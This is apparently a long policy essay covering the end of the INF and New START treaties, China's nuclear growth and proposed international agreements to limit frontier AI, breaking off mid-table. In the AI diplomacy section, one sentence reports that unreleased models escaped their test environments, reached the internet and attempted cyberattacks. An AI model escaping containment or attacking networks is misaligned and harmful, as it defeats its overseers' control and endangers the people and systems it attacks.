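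The airfield is five kilometres from the Russian border, so putting the missile there barely extends its reach. Russia presumably wanted to tie Belarus more closely to its defence and to worry NATO governments. In September 2026, Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of an Oreshnik brigade were in Belarus (Murdoch, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*, 2026). The following month, a Belarusian official also described the missile as stationed there (RIA Novosti, *В Белоруссии рассказали, что защищает "Орешник"*, 2026). The INF Treaty, which Belarus had also implemented, would have barred both countries from the deployment.

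### American missiles for Europe

Russia had cited the Biden administration's plan, announced in July 2024, to temporarily station a unit with Typhon in Germany while European countries developed their own long-range missiles. In May 2026 the Trump administration moved to withdraw thousands of troops from Germany and effectively shelved the plan, according to Höller (2026), in *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown*. ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) describes a media report that Pentagon officials were worried about provoking Russia.

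In July 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced that Germany would buy Tomahawks and station them on its soil. Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026) reports that the deal also includes Typhon launchers and that the government is keeping their number secret. The INF Treaty would have barred the United States from making those launchers for any country. Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026) reports that internal documents now put the first German Tomahawk in 2031, twelve years after the treaty ended.

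Russia gained less from the exit than a compliant state would have, because it already had the 9M729. But it no longer had to hide or deny such missiles, and it could test, mass-produce and station the Oreshnik openly. It is uncertain how much of this the treaty would have prevented. Russia had secretly built one banned missile in peacetime and might have built another during a war. It also had a partial legal excuse, because it had developed the Oreshnik from the RS-26, which counted as an ICBM under the treaty's rules after a test just beyond 5,500 km. The United States lost no inspections by leaving, since those had ended in 2001, but it could no longer accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. European governments lost a legal reason to object to missiles that can reach nearly all of their capitals.

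## China's nuclear growth and the expiry of New START, 2020 to 2026

The ABM and INF treaties banned weapons that some American officials wanted for use against outside states. New START let the United States and Russia keep their long-range missiles and bombers and limited only how many they could have. By the 2020s, American officials doubted that the limits, agreed in 2010 with only Russia in mind, allowed enough weapons to deter China as well. The United States let the treaty expire on 5 February 2026 without ever giving notice of withdrawal. It did not accept a Russian offer to keep to the limits for another year.

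### What New START limited

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including empty launchers. Each warhead on a missile counted separately, while a bomber counted as one warhead however many weapons it could carry. The limits did not cover warheads in storage or shorter-range weapons. Each country could carry out 18 on-site inspections a year, and the two exchanged figures for their forces every six months.

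In the last New START data exchange, for 1 September 2022, the United States declared 1,420 warheads on 659 missiles and bombers, and Russia declared 1,549 on 540. The treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads therefore left the United States room for 130 more and Russia room for one.

### The attempt to include China in 2020

Trump's first administration wanted China to join the talks before the United States extended New START. Its arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, invited China to a meeting with Russia in Vienna in June 2020 and, when no Chinese delegation came, posted a photograph of empty seats behind Chinese flags. The United States then had more than ten times as many warheads as China, and Fu Cong, the Chinese official responsible for arms control, said in July that China would be happy to take part if the United States first came down to China's level.

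In October the administration stopped insisting on immediate Chinese participation. It offered Russia a one-year extension in return for a freeze on all warheads, including those for short-range weapons. Russia accepted a freeze but refused the additional verification the United States wanted, and the two governments had not reached an agreement when Trump lost the election.

President Biden extended New START for five years in February 2021. The Pentagon had already forecast that China's stockpile, which it put in the low 200s of warheads, would at least double within a decade. But twice that number would have been less than a third of the warheads New START let each party deploy, so the forecast was a weak reason to give up limits on Russia. In the summer of 2021, researchers studying satellite images found three fields of new missile silos in the Chinese desert. A one-year extension would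 have let the United States reconsider with that information, though it would also have given Russia an early chance to leave.

### Russia's suspension and its offer

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. When President Putin suspended Russian participation in February 2023, he complained mainly about Western support for Ukraine. He also said the parties would have to settle how to count the British and French arsenals before Russia returned to the treaty, a demand the Soviet Union had dropped in 1986. Those arsenals had changed little since Russia signed New START, and the war explains the timing of the suspension much better than they do.

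Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits anyway. Without inspections or data, the United States could not fully confirm that it did. The State Department later judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2023 and might have slightly exceeded it at times.

On 22 September 2025, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States informally keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called this a "good idea", but Russia's foreign ministry confirmed the day before the expiry that it had received no formal answer (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). American and Russian representatives in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding. A Russian spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. On 11 February 2026, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said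 that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, was the most prominent advocate of accepting the offer. In *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026), she argued for keeping the limits a year longer. Peters (2026), in *Extending New START Treaty Not in National Interest*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, asked what the United States would gain from a political agreement if it had no way to verify Russian compliance. Peters had a point about warheads, since satellite images cannot show how many a missile carries, but they can show silos, submarines and bombers, so an informal limit on those would have been easier to check.

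### How fast China's arsenal grew

Zhang (2026) estimates in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States, and has about 620 now. The Pentagon's annual reports show a steeper rise because they start from a lower figure.

| Pentagon report | Chinese warheads | ICBM launchers | ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
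| 2020 | Low 200s | 100 | 100 |
| 2022 | More than 400 | 300 | 300 |
| 2023 | More than 500 | 500 | 350 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | 550 | 400 |

The Pentagon's figures show China's stockpile roughly tripling in four years, whereas Zhang's show it slightly more than doubling in seven. The growth in launchers is easier to confirm because silos are visible from space. The three desert fields can hold up to 320 missiles, and China has also been adding silos for its older liquid-fuel ICBMs. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* notes that China now has more ICBM launchers than the United States, although many of the silos are empty.

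The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new silos. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, who monitor the sites with commercial satellite images, had not found enough evidence to confirm this, according to Korda (2026) in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. The Pentagon may have relied on other intelligence.

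The American and Russian arsenals are both much larger than China's. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, six times China's, in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). The same research group puts Russia's at about 4,300, according to Breaking Defense (2025), while US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, puts it at 4,600. The gap is wider still for warheads ready to fire. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, and Kristensen (2026) thinks it may have had only about 34 on missiles in January 2026, an estimate he calls very uncertain. Under New START's rules, China would have used only a tiny part of the 1,550-warhead limit.

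The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but it said in the same report that the stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 because production had slowed. To grow from 620 warheads now to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year, close to the pace the Pentagon reported between 2020 and 2024. That is possible, and Kristensen believes China has probably produced, or is producing, dozens of warheads beyond those assigned to its forces. China would probably need new plutonium at some point, and it has not made large quantities since the early 1990s. It is building two reactors that could supply more, and Zhang considers the shortage a weaker constraint than analysts often assume. The Pentagon has not repeated its earlier projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035 in its reports since 2022.

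### The American reasons

The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, explained the decision to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva. He said that even if the treaty could lawfully have been extended again, another extension would not have been "beneficial for the United States – or the world" (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*).

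DiNanno called China's unrestricted build-up "the crux of the problem". New START limited nearly all deployed US nuclear weapons but none of China's. He argued that China had used the period of American and Russian restraint to expand its arsenal, and that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was therefore no longer appropriate.

His other complaints were about Russia. New START did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which he said numbered in the thousands, or two of its new weapons, the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. He also accused Russia of repeatedly violating its agreements. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, put more weight on Russia's suspension of the treaty. In *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, Rubio argued that a treaty needs at least two parties, so the United States would have been binding itself alone. This overlooks Russia's promise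 to keep to the numerical limits, but that promise meant little once Russia had ended the inspections used to verify it.

China was a real reason for letting the limits lapse, but probably not a necessary one. Most of the complaints about Russia would have applied even if China had built nothing. Russia already had its large stock of short-range weapons in 2010, when the Senate approved New START and asked for later talks about them. Trump also told the *New York Times* in January that he thought China should be part of a new treaty but that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". That is hard to reconcile with Rubio's statement a month later that arms control could no longer involve only the United States and Russia.

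New START's limits would not have restrained China even if it had joined. A Chinese arsenal of 1,000 warheads, all deployed, would still be 550 below the treaty's limit of 1,550. To slow China's buildup, the United States would have had to persuade it to accept a lower limit than the other two parties, or persuade Russia to join in much deeper cuts.

In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would withdraw from the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the convention. Like the United States with China and the INF Treaty, they wanted the option of using a weapon that their likely opponent had. But Russia already had the world's largest stock of such mines when Finland and Poland joined the ban in 2012.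 Their view of how likely they were to need mines changed after Russia invaded Ukraine, where it has laid them on a huge scale. Unlike a two-party treaty, the convention continues without the five and still has more than 150 parties.

### Deterring two rivals at once

For decades American planners assumed that a force large enough to deter Russia could also deal with China. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, a former head of Strategic Command, as saying China was no longer a "lesser included case". In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress recommended that the United States plan for Russia and China attacking at the same time, and adjust its forces for more targets.

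American war plans include strikes on an enemy's nuclear weapons to reduce the damage it could do, so each new Chinese silo adds a target. If planners assign two warheads to each of the 320 new silos, in case one fails, they need 640, or about 41% of the deployed warheads New START allowed, and those would be unavailable against Russia. Planners cannot safely ignore the empty silos, because China could fill them and an attacker might not know which ones held missiles.

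Advocates of a larger force add that a war with one rival might tempt the other to attack elsewhere. If the United States had used many of its weapons in the first war, it would need a reserve to deter the other rival. DiNanno also said that allies might doubt American protection if they thought the force was too small for both rivals.

Critics instead judge the arsenal by whether it can deter an attack through the threat of retaliation. That requires enough warheads to survive a first strike and reach their targets, a number that does not rise with every missile silo an enemy builds. The United States has around a thousand warheads on submarines, and neither Russia nor China is known to be able to find those submarines reliably at sea. Johnson argued on similar grounds that the New START limits were sufficient against both countries. Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires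 A More Coherent Approach* argues that if the nuclear powers kept their strategic launchers at present numbers, none of them would lose its ability to deter a nuclear attack.

The disagreement over adding warheads is therefore mostly about what the weapons should do. People who want the United States to be able to destroy most Chinese missiles before launch have good reason to want more warheads, but people who think a threat of retaliation is enough do not, unless China finds a way to hunt American submarines or allies stop believing the threat.

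Aiming to destroy China's silos is also expensive, because China can respond by building more. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao 2026) explains that the United States regards limiting damage as a sensible goal, while Chinese analysts see it as preparation to fight and win a nuclear war. Zhang argues that fear of such an attack, together with American missile defences, was the main cause of China's build-up, and that Chinese leaders settled the scale of the new force in 2015 and 2016. If Zhang is right, China was largely responding to a perceived American threat rather than exploiting American restraint, as DiNanno claims. But New START limited numbers and did not stop the United States from making its missiles more accurate, so China's fear of attack could have grown despite American restraint.

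Gottemoeller agreed that China's growth was a problem but drew the opposite conclusion about Russia. Russia and the United States can both "upload", meaning put stored warheads on missiles that have room for them, and she told a Senate committee in February 2026 that Russia could do this faster. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reported her view that facing China's build-up and "a rapid Russian upload campaign" together would harm American security. Neither country had an obvious interest in uploading first. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* argued that the expiry would not necessarily lead to an arms race or a large American build-up.

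DiNanno said the end of New START allowed the United States to expand its existing forces and develop new nuclear weapons for regional use if the president ordered it. The treaty had never limited regional weapons, but its end allowed the United States to deploy more than 1,550 warheads on long-range forces.

### Why China refuses three-way limits

Chinese officials say that the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first because their arsenals are so much larger. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated this in reply to DiNanno in February 2026 and said China would not join negotiations "at this stage". He also urged the United States to accept Putin's offer, which would have benefited China by limiting both of its larger rivals while requiring nothing of China.

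Each obvious form of a three-way agreement would give at least one country a reason to refuse. A freeze at present numbers would keep China's arsenal permanently smaller than the other two. Equal limits at a low level would require the United States and Russia to destroy most of their weapons, while equal limits at a high level would legitimize a Chinese build-up. Trump told Fox News in November that when he asked China to stop, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. He said that would be hard for him to do, although it would leave the United States with about 1,700, still well above China's projected number for 2030.

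Verification is a further obstacle. A country with a small arsenal may feel safer if its enemies don't know exactly how many weapons it has or where they are, and inspections would reveal both. Openness is less risky for a country with a larger arsenal. China's silos are already visible, so secrecy protects it less than it used to, although outsiders still cannot tell how many contain missiles.

Disputes over Taiwan have also disrupted talks. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear weapons in Washington in November 2023, but China then declined to continue, citing American arms sales to the island. In 2026 the two sides met quietly on the sidelines of other meetings to discuss American accusations that China had carried out nuclear tests.

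### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration contains two sentences on nuclear weapons. In the first, they repeat Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the second, they promise a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

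The declaration sets no limits and gives no date for talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told RIA Novosti that the declaration might become a starting point but that there were no grounds to expect two-way or three-way negotiations soon.

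Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, thought the dialogue was useful but far from sufficient. He noted in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, Britain and France had held regular nuclear discussions since 2010 without producing any arms control. The five had also issued a stronger statement in January 2022, which mentioned the goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

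China's position may have changed in one respect. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's published remarks called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates. Xi may have left it out only to avoid an argument with his guests, and China has not said it has dropped the condition.

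### A common ceiling of 700

Two days after the summit, the American arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis proposed a pledge for the new dialogue to discuss. Each president would promise to stay at or below 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two did (Lewis 2026, *The 700 Club*). That was New START's limit, and all three countries are already under it.

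| Country | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Total | Room below 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2022) | 396 | 220 | 43 | 659 | 41 |
| Russia (2022) | 310 | About 160 | Up to 70 | 540 | 160 |
| China (2025) | 400 | Up to 72 | About 20 | About 492 | About 208 |
| China, if every launcher is loaded | 550 | Up to 72 | About 20 | About 642 | About 58 |

A limit on missiles and bombers would avoid the biggest difference among the United States, Russia and China, which is in their numbers of warheads. No country would have to dismantle anything. Lewis thinks the countries could use satellites to count the weapons, so China would not have to admit inspectors, and the only document needed would be each country's list of the weapons covered by the limit. If the limit were equal, China would also not have to formally accept a lower rank, as it would under a freeze.

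Lewis acknowledges that New START's rules fit China badly. The treaty's limit of 700 counted a missile in a silo but not an empty silo, and the dispute over the Pentagon's figure of 100 loaded Chinese silos suggests that outsiders may not be able to tell which silos are loaded. The three countries could avoid the problem by counting every silo as full, but that would leave China room for only about 58 more launchers. China's H-6N bomber also fits poorly, because it carries a ballistic missile and probably lacks the range that New START required of a heavy bomber. This matters less than the silos because only about 20 aircraft are involved.

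The lack of a warhead limit is a more serious weakness. Several of China's ICBMs can carry more than one warhead. If China put three on each of the 400 ICBMs in Lewis's table, it would have 1,200 warheads on those missiles without adding a launcher. The United States and Russia could also add warheads to their missiles. New START controlled this with a limit of 1,550 warheads and with inspections in which one side counted the warheads on a missile chosen from the other's force. Kimball's alternative is a freeze by five countries, including Britain and France, with a promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. That promise would address the problem, but governments could not check it by satellite.

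The ceiling would also not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which DiNanno had described as an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States. Lewis presents the ceiling as a way to gain time before the three countries commit to new missiles and bombers, because governments find such programmes hard to stop once started. American officials who want to match both rivals combined would still object, because Russia and China together already have more than 1,000 deployed missiles and bombers by Lewis's figures, and the ceiling would let the United States add only 41 to its 659.

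## Proposed AI agreements and their rules for outside states

Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. No government has accepted a binding limit on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), but researchers have drafted agreements that would bind the leading AI states. Like the naval negotiators of 1930, these researchers had to decide what to do about countries that do not join and keep building frontier AI.

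### Diplomacy in 2026

Advocates of limits mainly fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to control it. They also worry that weaker systems will help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. A company or country that slows down by itself may lose its lead to a rival, so most proposals have several slow down together.

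According to Finke, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they would prefer slower development, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace. Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that these calls followed several incidents in which unreleased models escaped from their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks.

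By then, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi in Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials were also preparing a dialogue on AI, and the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to use it to discuss how fast the leading models should improve. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the officials held the dialogue, though Trump was publicly rejecting limits and China was courting other countries with its open-source models.

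The September summit produced no limits on AI. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed only to continue their dialogue and to discuss a way to notify each other about AI incidents.

Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The day after the meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use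 AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even a detailed version would govern how armies use AI and leave both countries free to build more capable systems.

OpenAI has proposed something closer to a real limit. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A perplexity of five means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among five equally likely words, so better models have lower figures. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's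 founders, proposed that AI companies agree on how much smarter than people their systems may become, and put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Perplexity would be an imperfect measure for such limits, because it doesn't show how well a model carries out tasks.

The OpenAI proposal is for an agreement among companies. A developer that did not join, in China or elsewhere, could exceed each limit without breaking a promise. The member companies would then have to ask governments to stop that developer, or reconsider their own restraint.

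### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join, and members to stop non-members from developing superintelligence.

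The draft's main limit is a cap on compute, the computing power used to train an AI model, which developers often count in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for smaller runs above 10²² FLOP. The cap is low by recent standards, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

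| Compute used in training | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run | Up to about two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The times are calculated for chips running at half their maximum speed. The draft lets an owner keep up to 16 H100s without international monitoring. Anyone with more must put them in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A group of 16 would take so long to reach the cap that a small hidden cluster would be of little use, unless its owner secretly linked it to many others.

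The draft separately caps further training of models that existed before the treaty, at 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning their developers have already published the trained parameters, so governments cannot prevent people from using them but might still prevent anyone from greatly improving them.

A compute cap weakens as training methods improve, because developers can get more capability from the same compute. The draft therefore restricts research into better methods, which may be its most controversial part. Developers could use only methods from an approved list in training runs above 10²² FLOP.

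The United States and China would have most of the power. They would be the first two members of an Executive Council that makes decisions by consensus and could admit other members later. A technical body under the council would keep track of chips, inspect data centres and propose changes to the limits. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A French company training a medium-sized model in France, for example, would need permission from both the United States and China.

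Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them, and its own amendments would take effect once its members agreed. A smaller country that joined would therefore accept in advance that the United States and China could change its obligations without its vote. This makes the treaty quick to amend, but it also gives a proud or suspicious government a good reason not to join.

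### Denying chips and using force

The draft's controls on chip supply are meant to make staying outside unattractive. Parties could usually sell AI chips to one another as long as the technical body tracked the sales. Sales to outside states would face a "presumption of denial", meaning they would be refused unless the seller could show a good reason. The same rule would apply to the machines that make AI chips. Other advanced chips, including the processors in modern phones and laptops, could go to outside states only with the technical body's permission.

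Controls on AI chips could be powerful because a few companies supply most of the world. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs for its most advanced chips. China is developing its own supply chain, but under this plan it would be a member and would have to apply the same controls.

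Taiwan is the most awkward outside case because the treaty could not work without its factories, but China regards the island as part of its territory and would hardly accept it as an equal party. The drafters suggest copying an arrangement from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it has declared itself bound by its principles and accepts international inspections under an agreement that also involves the United States.

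Joining would let a state buy chips, make them and run existing AI services, all under supervision. But the draft does not cut outside states off from AI completely. Their companies could still rent computing power in members' data centres, where inspectors would watch for banned training. The commentary suggests that members could end this access if they needed more pressure. At least at first, an outside state would lose more of its independence than its use of AI, and some governments might find that tolerable.

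Denying an outside state new chips does nothing about those it already owns or smuggles in. Members would try to find out how the state was using these chips, mainly through their own intelligence agencies. If it seemed to be working towards superintelligence, they would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

Article XII of the draft would permit "Protective Actions" against any state, whether or not it had joined, but only as a last resort. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. It could not use the danger as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The commentary cites as precedents the 2010 cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges,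 the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

The threshold for such an attack could be quite low. The draft treats anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without authorisation as trying to create superintelligence, and Article XII appears to extend this assumption to outside states. If so, a country that had never signed could be attacked for a training run smaller than the one DeepSeek carried out in 2024. The limits include a safety margin because nobody can predict exactly when a larger model becomes dangerous.

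Article XII also has a weak legal basis for strikes against outside states. The members could not sign away an outside state's protection against attack under the UN Charter. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, but that article refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would regard a training run as one. The clause would have more effect among the members. By joining, each would promise not to treat another member's justified strike as aggression and not to retaliate. In practice, China would agree in advance not to punish the United States for bombing a data centre in a third country, and the United States would promise China the same.

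### Leaving the draft treaty

The draft has no end date, and its supreme interests clause uses almost the same words as the nuclear treaties. A party must give twelve months' notice to withdraw, twice as long as under the ABM and INF treaties. During those months, it would also have to remove every large group of AI chips, and the equipment for making more, from its territory or destroy them under supervision. After leaving, it could face the same protective actions as any other outside state.

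No earlier treaty discussed here restricted a departing party in this way. The United States left the ABM Treaty to build interceptors, and it was free to build missiles after leaving the INF Treaty. Under this draft, a party worried about an outside state's AI could leave only by giving up the means to match it. The supreme interests clause would therefore be almost useless for the purpose the United States used it for in 2001. A party with this worry is supposed to stay in and help stop the outside state.

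Scher and colleagues chose this rule because they fear one departure would start a race. They admit it may be hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then accepted years of sanctions rather than give up its weapons. The United States or China would be far harder to coerce. The commentary suggests stronger methods that are not part of the basic draft. Switches could let each country shut down the other's chips, locks could stop a chip from working unless several governments keep renewing its licence, or important data centres could be put in third countries, which could confiscate them.

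If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the council would have to approve the change. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) argues that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI, so this provision seems sensible. But the drafters mostly expect to tighten the limits, in case better methods make smaller training runs dangerous. The United States and China could agree to raise the cap if an outside state passed it. Unlike Britain, which could raise its own tonnage in 1936, neither could do so alone, and the draft does not set a point at which an increase would be due.

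### Finke's four-month notice period

Finke borrows the idea of a compute cap from this draft but makes less optimistic assumptions about enforcement. The parties are China and the members of NATO. They press other states to join, but cannot reliably prevent those states from obtaining chips or even predict when they will. The parties also cannot switch off each other's data centres. They comply mainly because breaking the agreement would damage their reputations.

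Finke designs the exit clause around a case in which an outside state, once far behind, has enough chips to train a model at the cap and has begun building a data centre for them. Once the data centre is finished, the state will be roughly level with the leading parties, so they need to be free of the cap early enough to stay ahead.

The notice period therefore depends on how fast a country can build a data centre. Finke assumes the cap corresponds roughly to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest planned construction of a very large, one-gigawatt centre takes twelve months. But a developer has completed one frontier data centre in about four months. Finke uses the shorter time and recommends four months' notice.

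Suppose an outside state starts building on 1 January and finishes on 1 May. A party that discovers the project immediately can give notice on 1 January, while one that takes two months to discover it can't give notice until 1 March.

| Notice period | Party gives notice on 1 January | Party gives notice on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, as in New START | Free one month before the centre opens | Free one month after |
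| 4 months, as Finke proposes | Free on the day it opens | Free two months after |
| 6 months, as in the ABM and INF treaties | Free two months after | Free four months after |
| 12 months, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Free eight months after | Free ten months after |

Four months is enough only if the party notices almost immediately and the outside state builds its data centre no faster than the current record. Finke acknowledges that construction could get faster. But after finishing the data centre, the outside state would still have to train a model, which can take weeks or months more. The parties would probably also have chips ready on the day the cap ended, so they might keep their lead despite a short delay.

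A short notice period makes the agreement safer against outside states but somewhat weakens trust between the parties, a drawback the timetable leaves out. If the United States can leave in four months because of an outside state, it can also leave in four months because it wants to overtake China, and China will have only that long to respond. Most international agreements give more warning. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined.

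Finke would not include an individual right of withdrawal if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Finke argues that such clauses have caused trouble, as in the American exit from the ABM Treaty and North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the parties would have little need of one. The paper also cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but this is a poor example of an agreement without an exit, because any party could end the treaty after 1936 with two years' notice, and Japan used this provision.

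Without the clause, the parties would also be betting that no capable outside state would appear later. If one did, a party might have to rely on the Vienna Convention's rule about a fundamental change of circumstances, which Finke thinks could cover this case. It could at least argue that the absence of such a state was an essential basis of its consent, since the negotiators drafted the treaty on that assumption.

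Finke's proposed agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which the parties could safely raise the cap. These would cover the risks of AI escaping human control, of catastrophic misuse and of severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

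The cap would therefore rise when AI had become safer, not because another country had made progress. This is why Finke gives withdrawal over extraordinary events a low score for "accuracy", meaning how well a condition for ending the limits reflects whether the risks have fallen. A party that leaves because an outside state is catching up may have good reasons, but the technology is no safer than before. The withdrawal clause lets each party protect itself, even if using it defeats the purpose of the agreement.

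### Pressure on China and from middle powers

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, address the earlier problem of getting China to join at all. They expect China to reject any agreement on the pace of AI that would leave it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, so that a deal that slows both countries becomes the better option for China. American controls on chip exports are the most obvious way to make that threat.

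The nuclear talks give their argument some support. China rejects a freeze on warheads, and it would have much the same reasons to reject a freeze on AI while the United States was ahead. But China may respond to a threat by making more of its own chips. If it succeeds, the United States will have less to bargain with next time.

This plan uses pressure at a different stage from the plan for a US–China council. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China already agree and will jointly pressure everyone else. Goldstein and Salib would have the United States pressure China into agreeing. A third country that caught up after their deal would still be a problem, though Washington and Beijing might then make similar threats together.

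Middle powers, countries with strong economies but without the leading AI companies, could also begin an agreement themselves. The United States and China would then be the outside states, and they would be far ahead of the parties from the start. A cap among countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would restrict very little frontier training, so the group would have to influence the United States and China to achieve much.

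A group of outside states that included the Netherlands and South Korea would have some means of stopping the two leaders in AI, the United States and China. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is Dutch, and two of the few companies that make the fast memory in AI chips, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. If both governments withheld these products, American and Chinese companies would struggle to expand. But both countries depend on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could put a great deal of pressure on them. Such a group would probably do better to press for a wider agreement than to try alone to stop both leaders.

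### Stopping outside states or matching them

None of these plans has an escalator clause like the one in the 1930 London Naval Treaty, so no party could raise its own limit without leaving the agreement.

| Plan | Who would accept limits | Response if an outside state catches up |
|---|---|---|
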